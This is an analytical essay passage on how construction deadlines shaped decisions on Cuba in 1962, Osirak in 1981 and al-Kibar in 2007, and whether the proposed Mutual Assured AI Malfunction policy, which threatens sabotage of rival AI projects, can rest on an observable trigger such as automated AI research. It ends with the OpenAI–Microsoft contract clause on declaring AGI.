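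## Construction sites as deadlines: Cuba in 1962, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

General Zia could deny that Pakistan was enriching uranium beyond 5 per cent because the evidence lay inside a plant that no inspector could enter. A missile base or a nuclear reactor is harder to hide during construction, because aircraft and satellites can photograph the site and analysts can estimate when it will be finished. If the finished installation would be much more dangerous to attack than the unfinished one, the estimated completion date becomes a deadline for an attack.

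A deadline gives leaders a reason to stop waiting, which a smoothly growing program does not. A government considering an attack usually has reason to wait, since diplomacy may work, a foreign supplier may withdraw, or the rival's leader may fall. But it loses the option to attack once the site is completed, so it should wait until shortly before the completion date and then decide. If it is unsure of the date, it has to decide before the earliest one it finds plausible.

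American leaders faced a deadline of this kind over Cuba in October 1962. Israeli leaders faced one over Iraq in 1981 and another over Syria in 2007.

### Kennedy's warning of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, and Republican senators alleged that they included nuclear missiles. US officials were asking what they could not accept, and the State Department's *230. Editorial Note* quotes a memorandum on "where and how we should draw the line". Kennedy drew it on 4 September. His *Statement on Cuba*, as printed by Teaching American History, confirms that Cuba had received anti-aircraft missiles and torpedo boats carrying missiles with a range of 15 miles, and that about 3,500 Soviet technicians were there or on their way. He said there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", but that if there were, "the gravest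 issues would arise".

The line had advantages. A ground-to-ground missile is a physical object, different in kind from an anti-aircraft missile, and spy planes could look for it. But the warning came too late to deter Khrushchev, who had decided on the deployment in May and whose ships had been carrying equipment to Cuba since July. In a speech on 22 October, preserved in the CIA's files, Kennedy said the operation was so large that it must have been "planned for some months". To respect the line, Khrushchev would have had to reverse his decision and call back ships, which is harder than never sending them.

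Kennedy probably thought he was forbidding something that Khrushchev would not do anyway. He secretly recorded a meeting with his advisers on the evening of 16 October. In the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, he remarks that few of them had expected such missiles in Cuba. As late as 19 September, the intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow would not run the risk. The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed because he could not see why the Soviet Union would surround Cuba with anti-aircraft missiles unless it had something to protect.

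The anti-aircraft weapons that Kennedy had tolerated also made it harder to find the weapons he had forbidden. According to W. W. Norton's edition of his recordings, the CIA had last photographed the relevant part of Cuba on 29 August, and another flight would be risky because new anti-aircraft sites might have appeared since. Kennedy approved a flight that would spend only 12 minutes over the island. The plane took its pictures on 14 October, 46 days after the previous ones.

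### "Offensive" and "defensive"

On 11 September the Soviet government said publicly that the arms it was sending to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". According to University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was in the Oval Office on 18 October when he denied any intention of putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, two days after Kennedy had seen photographs of them.

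Gromyko's denial was a lie, but the September statement was at least arguable. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba the year before, and missiles that deterred another one would in a sense defend the island. Whether a weapon is offensive depends on what its owner wants it for, so "offensive" has the same weakness as "introduce" had in Washington's dealings with Israel. "Ground-to-ground" leaves much less to argue about. At the meeting on 16 October, Secretary of State Rusk asked whether any 65-foot Soviet missile had a range of only 15 miles, and none did. Whatever Moscow called it, the length of the missile in the photograph was enough to show that it crossed the line.

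### Two weeks or six hours

The CIA's deputy director, General Marshall Carter, told the meeting that there were three sites with four launchers each, and that the missiles could reach about 1,100 miles. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy pressed him on how he knew. Carter answered that the sites matched others in the Soviet Union, which analysts had studied with the help of test firings and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. Without that knowledge, analysts could have learned far less from the photographs.

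Carter estimated that all the missiles could be operational within two weeks, and one of them much sooner. But the missiles were mobile, and their crews could in principle set them up and fire them in six hours. Defense Secretary McNamara recognized the problem, saying "we don't know how much time has started". Carter also had no evidence of nuclear warheads near the launchers. The first warheads had reached Cuba on 4 October, so the visible work was a poor guide to how dangerous the sites already were.

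The estimate mattered because several men in the room thought they could not attack once the missiles were ready. McNamara said the danger would then be so great that "I believe we would decide against it". Kennedy called attacking then "too much of a gamble". The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They assumed the Soviet Union would not start a nuclear war and favoured an attack whether or not the missiles were operational, so the two-week estimate was much less of a deadline for them.

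Kennedy also wanted to tell allies and the public what he had found, to win their support. But if he did so before a strike, he said, "we lose all the advantages of our strike". The crews could move the missiles under trees or make them ready to fire. His brother Robert suggested announcing the discovery while American planes circled overhead. If the crews began moving missiles into place, "that would be the trigger" for an attack. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not see how this could work. Announcing a threat can deter an enemy, but it also gives him time to hide his weapons.

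### Kennedy's regret

Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara replied that the Chiefs thought "substantially" and that he thought "not at all". Kennedy leaned towards McNamara, since the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities with missiles fired from its own territory. He then said, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." The version of the transcript in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* records laughter just before this, so he may have been half joking. But he was serious when he went on to argue that doing nothing would increase the risks to the United States, because he had already said it would not allow the missiles.

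If McNamara was right, the missiles did not shift power enough to justify a war, and Kennedy's own warning had raised the stakes. Naftali and Zelikow point out, however, that the government's working-level analysts all thought missiles in Cuba would strengthen the Soviet position. Kennedy also feared that Khrushchev would use them to put pressure on the West in Berlin. Still, Kennedy's remark is unusually direct evidence that a leader can draw a red line for short-term reasons and then feel bound to enforce it over something he might otherwise have tolerated.

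The warning also affected what kind of attack the group considered. The Chiefs wanted several days of air strikes, with up to 1,000 sorties a day, against airfields and anti-aircraft sites as well as the missiles. Bundy preferred to hit the missiles alone, arguing that the United States would then be doing only what it had repeatedly and publicly said it would have to do.

Kennedy did neither. The deadline made him decide within a week, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which could keep further weapons out but could not stop work on the missiles already ashore. He let the deadline pass, and by 27 October the CIA judged that most of the medium-range sites were operational. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, after Kennedy had publicly offered not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

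### Osirak before it was "hot"

A government that wants to bomb a reactor has two reasons to do it before the reactor starts. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but once the reactor starts, the splitting atoms fill the fuel with intensely radioactive products such as iodine-131 and caesium-137. A bomb that broke open the core of such a "hot" reactor could spread them over the surrounding country. Start-up also begins the production of plutonium, which the owner can later remove and hide.

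Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976, and construction began near Baghdad in 1979. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981. In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said its sources had given two dates for start-up, the beginning of July and the beginning of September. It said that no Israeli government could have contemplated an attack after start-up, because of the "lethal fallout" over Baghdad. Israel attacked a little over three weeks before the earlier date. It chose a Sunday in the hope that foreign staff would be away, and the statement claimed that none had been hurt, but the raid killed a French engineer and ten Iraqi soldiers.

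*Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, a memorandum to President Reagan by Feith and Allen (1981), reports that the United States shared Israel's view that the reactor could run within weeks of receiving its remaining fuel. The fallout claim is more doubtful, because the physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected the idea that bombing the reactor after start-up would have spread fallout over Baghdad. If he was right, start-up was less of a barrier to an attack than Begin said. But Begin's ministers did not have Wilson's findings, and even a mistaken belief that it cannot attack after a certain day gives a government a deadline.

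Begin had been preparing for this date for almost a year. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* describes how he summoned the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, in July 1980 and asked for help stopping uranium shipments to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis warned Washington to expect some kind of Israeli action within six months. The raid came later than he predicted, but still before the reactor was operational. Lewis wrote afterward that his talks had persuaded him that "before the Iraqi reactor became operational, the Israeli forces would destroy it".

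Israel used the time to try alternatives to a raid. It had already sabotaged equipment for the reactor in France in 1979, and in 1980 it killed a leading scientist in the Iraqi program. It also gave Washington time to press France and Italy, Iraq's suppliers. But Time's *Attack* reports that ministers approved the plan for a raid in October 1980, over the objections of Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and others who feared for relations with the United States. Lewis, in NonPro Archive's *Pages 73-78 from Box 91139* (2023), also recounts Begin saying that he made the decision months before the attack. The start-up date set the deadline for a raid that Begin had already decided to carry out.

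Begin also faced an election on 30 June, which he won, and a successor might have cancelled the attack. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of a National Security Archive essay, adds that many people thought Begin also wanted to frighten Syria into removing missiles from Lebanon. The election and the earlier start-up date were only a day or so apart, so we cannot tell from the timing of the raid which mattered more to him.

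### What Osirak was for

The Israeli statement said that sources "beyond any doubt" had shown that Iraq meant to make atomic bombs with the reactor. American officials were worried, but less certain. In July 1979, according to Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), American diplomats told Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability. In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that Washington thought Iraq wanted a nuclear weapons "option". After the raid, according to JTA's *State Dept. Reiterates U.S. Has No Evidence of Iraq Bomb Plans*, the department repeated that the United States had no evidence that Iraq planned to build a bomb. This need not contradict the earlier assessments, because a government can want the means to build a bomb without having a plan to build it.

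Two years later the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. Its report *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) said the work had been at a rudimentary stage a few months before the raid, well behind Pakistan's. It also estimated how much plutonium Iraq could make with a rebuilt Osirak. Natural uranium in the empty positions of the core would yield about 1 kg a year, so Iraq would need several years to make enough for one bomb. A blanket of uranium around the core might yield 10 kg a year, but Iraq could hardly build one without French technicians or IAEA inspectors noticing.

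France had also taken secret precautions, such as irradiating the fuel before delivery to make it harder for Iraq to use in a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) concludes from declassified American papers that the Europeans had probably already contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The historical essay is more cautious and says it is unclear whether France told Israel about these measures. The CIA, however, expected that Iraq's long-range program would "probably" lead to a weapons capability eventually.

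Begin knew from the photographs and the start-up date how long he could put off a decision. He still had to judge whether Saddam Hussein would try to build a bomb, whether inspectors would catch him and what he would do with one.

### Al-Kibar and the last visible step

The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was much harder to recognise. Syria began building it in about 2001, with North Korean help, in a desert canyon near the Euphrates. Construction had gone on for about five years before Israel discovered it, according to *Israel's 2007 Strike on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* by Herzog (2018), who was chief of staff to Israel's defence minister when Israel found it. Tamir Pardo, a former head of the Mossad, called the delay "an echoing failure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IDF intel chief rejects critics, says Syrian reactor never turned hot*.

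*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how Syria put thin walls and a false roof around the reactor hall to disguise its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Satellite pictures showed a large plain building with no visible cooling system, heavy ventilation or power lines. In the spring of 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some from inside. Analysts matched the windows and ducts in these photographs to the building in the satellite pictures, which left them in no doubt that it was a reactor.

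Once they knew this, they could use the satellite pictures to help estimate when the reactor would start. It needed water from the Euphrates, and Syria finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house in early August. The officials said that the reactor could then start at any time without further work that they could observe, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

Months before the strike, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had set a deadline for destroying the Syrian reactor. Middle East Forum's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* recounts that he telephoned President George W. Bush, asked him to bomb the site, and stressed that somebody had to destroy it by late August or early September. Bush did not agree to bomb it, and Israel did so on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

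The United States and Israel had shared their intelligence and agreed on nearly all of it. American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea had long been cooperating with Syria on nuclear matters. At the time of the strike they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping at the site. They believed with low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons. They could think of no other use for it, but they had found no plant nearby for separating plutonium from used fuel and no work on a bomb. Five years earlier the American agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons, and they were now careful to distinguish what they had seen from what they inferred.

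### Why the same date led to different decisions

Olmert and Bush faced the same reactor and timetable but drew different conclusions. *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (Yadlin and Siman-Tov, 2018), by two former Israeli intelligence officers, explains that the Americans were counting the time until Syria had a usable weapon, while the Israelis were counting the time until they could no longer bomb the reactor. Even with a running reactor, Syria would still have needed a separation plant and a missile that could carry a warhead. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Defense Secretary Robert Gates both opposed a strike, and some officials feared that Israel would drag the United States into a third war. Washington shared Israel's goal of keeping the reactor from ever running but preferred to combine diplomacy with a threat of force.

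The likely severity of retaliation also differed. Kennedy's advisers expected the Soviet Union to respond to an attack on Cuba, perhaps in Berlin, which could have escalated to nuclear war. Iraq in 1981 was already fighting Iran, had no border with Israel and had no missiles that could reach it. Syria in 2007 bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons, so Israel said nothing in public after the raid. Israeli intelligence officers had judged that silence would let President Bashar al-Assad avoid admitting that he had built a secret reactor and failed to defend it. Assad did not retaliate. Knowing the reactor's completion date would have been of little use to Olmert if he had expected a full-scale war.

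Amos Yadlin flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israel's military intelligence in 2007, so he is hardly a neutral judge of either attack. But *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin, 2018) identifies a real difficulty with attacking a reactor before start-up. Early on, an attack is feasible but other countries see little justification for it, and "by the time legitimacy arrives, attack is not an option". A weapon test would prove what the reactor was for, but only years after it became too dangerous to bomb. In 1981 the start-up date helped Begin to act, but it did not persuade his main ally, the United States, that he was right. The United States voted for the Security Council resolution condemning Israel and suspended deliveries of F-16s.

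These cases are the strongest support in the nuclear record for the idea that leaders use a recognisable moment to decide when to act. But in the two reactor cases, as with Israel's later red lines for Iran, that moment was the attacker's own estimate of when it would lose the option to strike, and Israel benefited from keeping its deadline secret from Syria. The reactor deadlines depended on the risk that bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive fallout. Satellites can also track the construction of a data centre, but switching one on creates no fallout risk that would rule out bombing it later.

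Governments can also learn not to build such conspicuous targets. Yadlin notes that centrifuge plants are easier to disperse, hide and protect than a reactor, and *Israel's Begin Doctrine* (Talbot 2023) says Iran spread its program over several sites after studying the two raids. Yadlin argues that both attacks still delayed the bomb for longer than anyone expected, partly because of the wars that followed. But *Revisiting Osirak*, in which the political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources, found that the raid on Iraq led it to start a secret weapons program, though by a slower technical route. Iraq spent much of the next decade trying to enrich uranium without a reactor, and the outside world learned how far it had got only when inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

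## The threat to sabotage rival AI projects and its missing trigger

Begin and Olmert each had to decide whether to attack a single building. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make the threat of sabotage a permanent policy, meant to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance. It depends on a threshold more than any other AI strategy does, because the rival has to know which actions would trigger sabotage, and the government making the threat has to know when the rival has taken them.

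*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival in control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and that if the rival lost control, nobody would be safe. They expect threatened states to disable a rival's superintelligence project, covertly if possible and by military force if necessary, and they think the leading powers are already in this position whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. Their precedents for preventive action include the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union and the American plans against China's nuclear program.

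### What would provoke sabotage

MAIM's general trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project, but Hendrycks and his co-authors attach no number or test to the word. A state can expect to lose its project, they write, "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The threshold therefore depends on the rival's opinion, which the state building the AI cannot learn by examining its own work. Iran had the same difficulty with Israeli red lines that depended on what Israel's air force could destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones that no technical fix will settle.

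Their most specific candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. They distinguish this from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. Suppose a company ran 10,000 copies of an AI system that did world-class research at 100 times human speed. By a crude count, that is the labour of a million researchers. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. MIRI notes that the appendix to the proposal names two further critical capabilities, expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack, but Hendrycks has treated the recursion as the main example of a red line.

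A government trying to detect a coming recursion would look first at chips and data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the correlation between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests at over 95 per cent, and chips, unlike ideas, can be counted. But a count doesn't show how a rival is using its chips, since the same machines can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon. MAIM therefore also relies on espionage and inspections. The inspections are modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits.

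MIRI argues that this plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat has little force until they can tell whether the rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections. They could instead threaten something the rival values that has no clear link to dangerous AI. MIRI thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail, and that anyone who obtained inspections this way should be very slow to trust those inspections.

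### Arnold's objections

The most detailed criticism of MAIM's observables is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. It makes four objections.

The first objection is that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress. New algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. Later work strengthens the objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's existing computers could sustain the equivalent of millions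 of top human researchers. If so, recursive self-improvement could begin without any new construction, in buildings that a rival had been watching for years.

Arnold's second objection is that MAIM depends on a rival having time to detect a breakthrough and respond, and fast progress might leave none. Governments that know this may not wait for clear evidence. Each may expect the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first.

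He also argues that development is too dispersed to follow. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some of them at several sites. China can probably monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, since security at American companies is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches its own citizens. Dispersal is the least convincing of the four objections for now. A laboratory can have offices in many cities, but a recursion on the scale Hendrycks describes needs a very large supply of chips, which few organisations have.

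The last objection is that spying is itself provocative. An agent who can report on a company's progress can usually also steal its work, so the target has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Each government would also try to hide or understate its progress, and a rival that discovered the deception would trust later reassurances less.

### How often would the alarm be false?

Arnold distinguishes two mistakes. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and assumes it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, the United States misses a powerful new model design and does nothing. Some invented figures show how the two mistakes affect a decision.

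Suppose a government regularly reviews its intelligence on a rival, and the chance that a recursion is under way at any given review is 5 per cent. It relies on one warning sign, such as a company moving much of its computing power from customers to internal research. The sign appears in 90 per cent of reviews when a recursion is under way, and in 10 per cent when there is none. In 1,000 reviews, it would appear in 45 of the 50 with a recursion and 95 of the 950 without one. About two in three of those 140 alarms would be false, even though the sign is right in 90 per cent of reviews.

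Now suppose that an attack costs the attacker 10 units in retaliation and other harm, and has an even chance of stopping a recursion if there is one. Call the loss from an unchecked recursion L, and the probability that one is under way p. The attack is worth its cost if

p × 0.5 × L > 10.

After an alarm, p is 45/140, or 32 per cent. Without an alarm, it is 5/860, or 0.6 per cent, because the sign misses 5 of the 50 real cases. The last column assumes a sign that is never wrong.

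| Feared loss (L) | Expected gain from attacking after an alarm | Expected gain from attacking with no alarm | Choice with this sign | Choice with a perfect sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.8 | 0.1 | Never attack | Attack after an alarm |
| 100 | 16 | 0.3 | Attack after an alarm | Attack after an alarm |
| 1,000 | 161 | 2.9 | Attack after an alarm | Attack after an alarm |
| 10,000 | 1,607 | 29 | Attack even with no alarm | Attack after an alarm |

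When the feared loss is 30, the government would attack if it were sure, but the sign is too unreliable for it ever to be sure. Analysts who say that the lack of a threshold makes war less likely have this situation in mind. At 100 or 1,000, the government attacks whenever the alarm sounds, and two times in three the rival wasn't doing what the government feared. At 10,000, it attacks even without an alarm. A clear threshold would make war more likely in the first row and prevent many mistaken attacks in the other three.

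The result depends heavily on how much the government would lose by attacking. If that is 100 units instead of 10, which may still be too low between nuclear powers, the government stays at peace when it fears losing 100 to a rival's AI, and waits for an alarm even when it fears losing 10,000. But MAIM's premise is that leaders will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to national survival, which puts them in the lower rows of the table, where the feared loss is larger.

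The government can also gain confidence by waiting. If a second, independent sign of the same quality appears, the probability of a real recursion rises from 32 to 81 per cent. Seeing both chip purchases and new power lines would add little, however, because the two signs aren't independent: both would also appear if China were building Arnold's cloud service.

### Levels and gaps

Better intelligence would not help if there is no obvious threshold to find, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected. Gradual progress is one reason to agree with them. Another is that the gap between rivals matters more than the level either has reached, as Oscar Delaney of IAPS argues. This reason would hold even if progress were sudden.

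Wildeford and Delaney estimated in an article that China was about six months behind the United States in the spring of 2025. A defender of MAIM who commented on the article agreed that the gap is what counts, but added that a recursion could widen it even if the lead in months stayed the same. If American progress became ten times faster while China's did not, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. This is the best argument for drawing the line at a recursion, because that is when a modest lead might become decisive.

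A red line defined by a gap would be awkward to enforce. A government would need to measure and compare its own progress and its rival's. The United States could also cross such a line without doing anything new, if a Chinese project failed. A lagging state can sometimes close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's model, which gives it less reason to attack.

Delaney breaks MAIM's prediction into three steps and puts a probability on each. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. He lists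 the lack of clear red lines among the reasons to doubt the second step, along with fear of escalation and China's hope of catching up, but he does not treat it as decisive.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's answer

The main reply to the critics is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks, MAIM's leading advocate, and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. They concede the critics' point that "AGI" would be a "vacuous" threshold and that threatening sabotage over it would not shape a rival's expectations. They would threaten sabotage over a recursion instead, and say that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation unaided.

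They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to miscalculated attacks, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states will be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, and so would do better to tell each other what they fear, agree on steps of escalation and open their projects to inspection. Whether this answers Arnold depends on what leaders would do without MAIM. If they are already close to attacking, clearer communication should reduce the danger. If Mazarr is right that Washington and Beijing are calm, MAIM's standing threats would create much of the danger they are supposed to manage.

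Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws with imprecise standards, such as the requirement to behave "reasonably". Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful because of the uncertainty.

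These examples show that a state can be vague about how much it will tolerate when it can see what its rival has done. A blackout is obvious to everyone, and an aircraft appears on radar. But a company could hand over its research to AI systems without anyone outside noticing, and then even a precise red line would not help.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, if all other communication fails, the rival will learn from the first, milder acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. This might work if the rival recognises the sabotage and knows which of its activities provoked it, but engineers could mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault.

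Proponents of MAIM compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is fair, but it only partly supports MAIM. Israel and the United States did not need a precise red line before they attacked, but a state in Iran's position would have learned that its enemies were dangerous but very little about which step to avoid.

Rehman and colleagues at RAND had another objection, which would apply even to a perfect red line. A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it slowed a determined rival, forced it to spend money on protection or steered it away from a recursion towards less dangerous methods. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, where people play the parts of governments, the American and Chinese players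 often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects without stopping either. The sample is small, but it suggests that states may begin low-level sabotage without a trigger.

### Days, months or years

David Abecassis, another critic, warned that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years.

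Chan and his co-authors, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, explain that an intelligence explosion depends on whether advances in AI speed up research enough to outweigh the tendency of each new discovery to take more effort than the last. Economists summarise this balance in a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

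Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that there could be other bottlenecks, such as training runs, which now take three months or more. Still, their estimate favours Hendrycks and Khoja over Abecassis, because it would leave time for a second warning sign, at least early on. Later, delays in intelligence would matter far more. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, a three-month-old report would miss advances that would take two and a half years at today's rate.

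The value r = 1 is a real threshold in the mathematics, with runaway growth on only one side of it. It would make a poor red line because nobody can observe r directly. Analysts would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour to estimate it well, and most companies keep such figures private.

### Attempts to sharpen the trigger

A government that wanted a numerical trigger could use the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves. Anthropic has published one such figure. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet", referring to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

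These figures illustrate Schelling's problem with points on a scale. If 26 per cent is acceptable, it is hard to say why 40 or 60 per cent should bring an attack. Only 100 per cent differs in kind, because people have then left the process. That makes it the natural focal point, and it is roughly where Hendrycks draws the line. But a trigger set there may come too late. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, raises the possibility that research will speed up substantially before it is fully automated, and asks Anthropic for measures that would give earlier warning. A company could also keep a few people in nominal charge and never reach 100 per cent.

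AI researchers disagree about whether such lines are worth drawing. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group split over red lines. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another participant suggested watching for an AI system that could train a small language model with almost no human help. That would be easy to recognise, but a system might manage it long before it could speed up work on the largest models. A third expected AI to pass any threshold chosen now without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly.

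Almost everyone Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, and those who doubted red lines often preferred compulsory reporting. Chan and colleagues similarly want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast its methods are improving. They also urge countries to clarify "whether and how they would deter" a rival from scaling up automated research, so they regard the question as unsettled eighteen months after Hendrycks and his co-authors raised it. But reports to an American agency could inform Beijing's decisions only if Washington shared them and Beijing believed them.

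MIRI's earlier red lines, at chip manufacture and the concentration of computing power, would not require looking inside companies, but they would change the purpose of the policy. Hendrycks wants to let AI advance while deterring the most dangerous ways of advancing it. MIRI doubts that anyone can separate dangerous progress from the rest, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research. MIRI would use deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, but a rival is less likely to accept a red line that rules out ordinary commercial progress.

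### Giving up the threat

Some analysts would avoid the trigger problem by making no threat. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States hide, disperse and protect its own systems so that they are hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. A government that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less to fear from failing to detect it, which puts it closer to the first row of the table above.

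Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects stay visible and vulnerable. If a rival fortified its data centres and refused inspection, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. Mazarr would soften the effect with public assurances and some transparency. But if the United States followed his advice while China followed Hendrycks's, China could see American efforts to survive an attack as a sign of hostility and attack in response.

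## Company declarations of AGI: the OpenAI–Microsoft contract and a RAND exercise

A foreign government could learn of an AI breakthrough without spies or satellites if the company responsible announced it. For several years OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a financial reason to make such an announcement. It had agreed with its largest investor, Microsoft, that some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI built AGI. Billions of dollars therefore depended on how AGI was defined and who could declare that it had been built. In Schelling's theory, people can create a threshold by agreement, and this contract is probably the most serious attempt to create one for AGI.

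### Rights that would end at AGI

Under a clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then through seven years of company statements.

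That definition is too loose for a contract. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A lawyer for Microsoft could also argue that software cannot outperform humans at plumbing or nursing, so AGI would require capable robots. The answers to these questions might move the date of AGI by years.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, since the power to declare it gave OpenAI possible leverage to change or end Microsoft's rights.

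The two companies seem to have dealt with this in private. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement they had made in 2023. Under that agreement, according to the report as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The profit test was more precise than the charter because accountants can count profits. But it was reportedly a test of the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast earnings. A foreign government would also have learned very little from it about the danger, since a company might earn $100 billion from a popular assistant with no military value and nothing from a system that could cripple a power grid.

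### Six months with an expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if it missed the year-end deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, a news article from late 2025. Microsoft could therefore ask for a lot in return for its approval.

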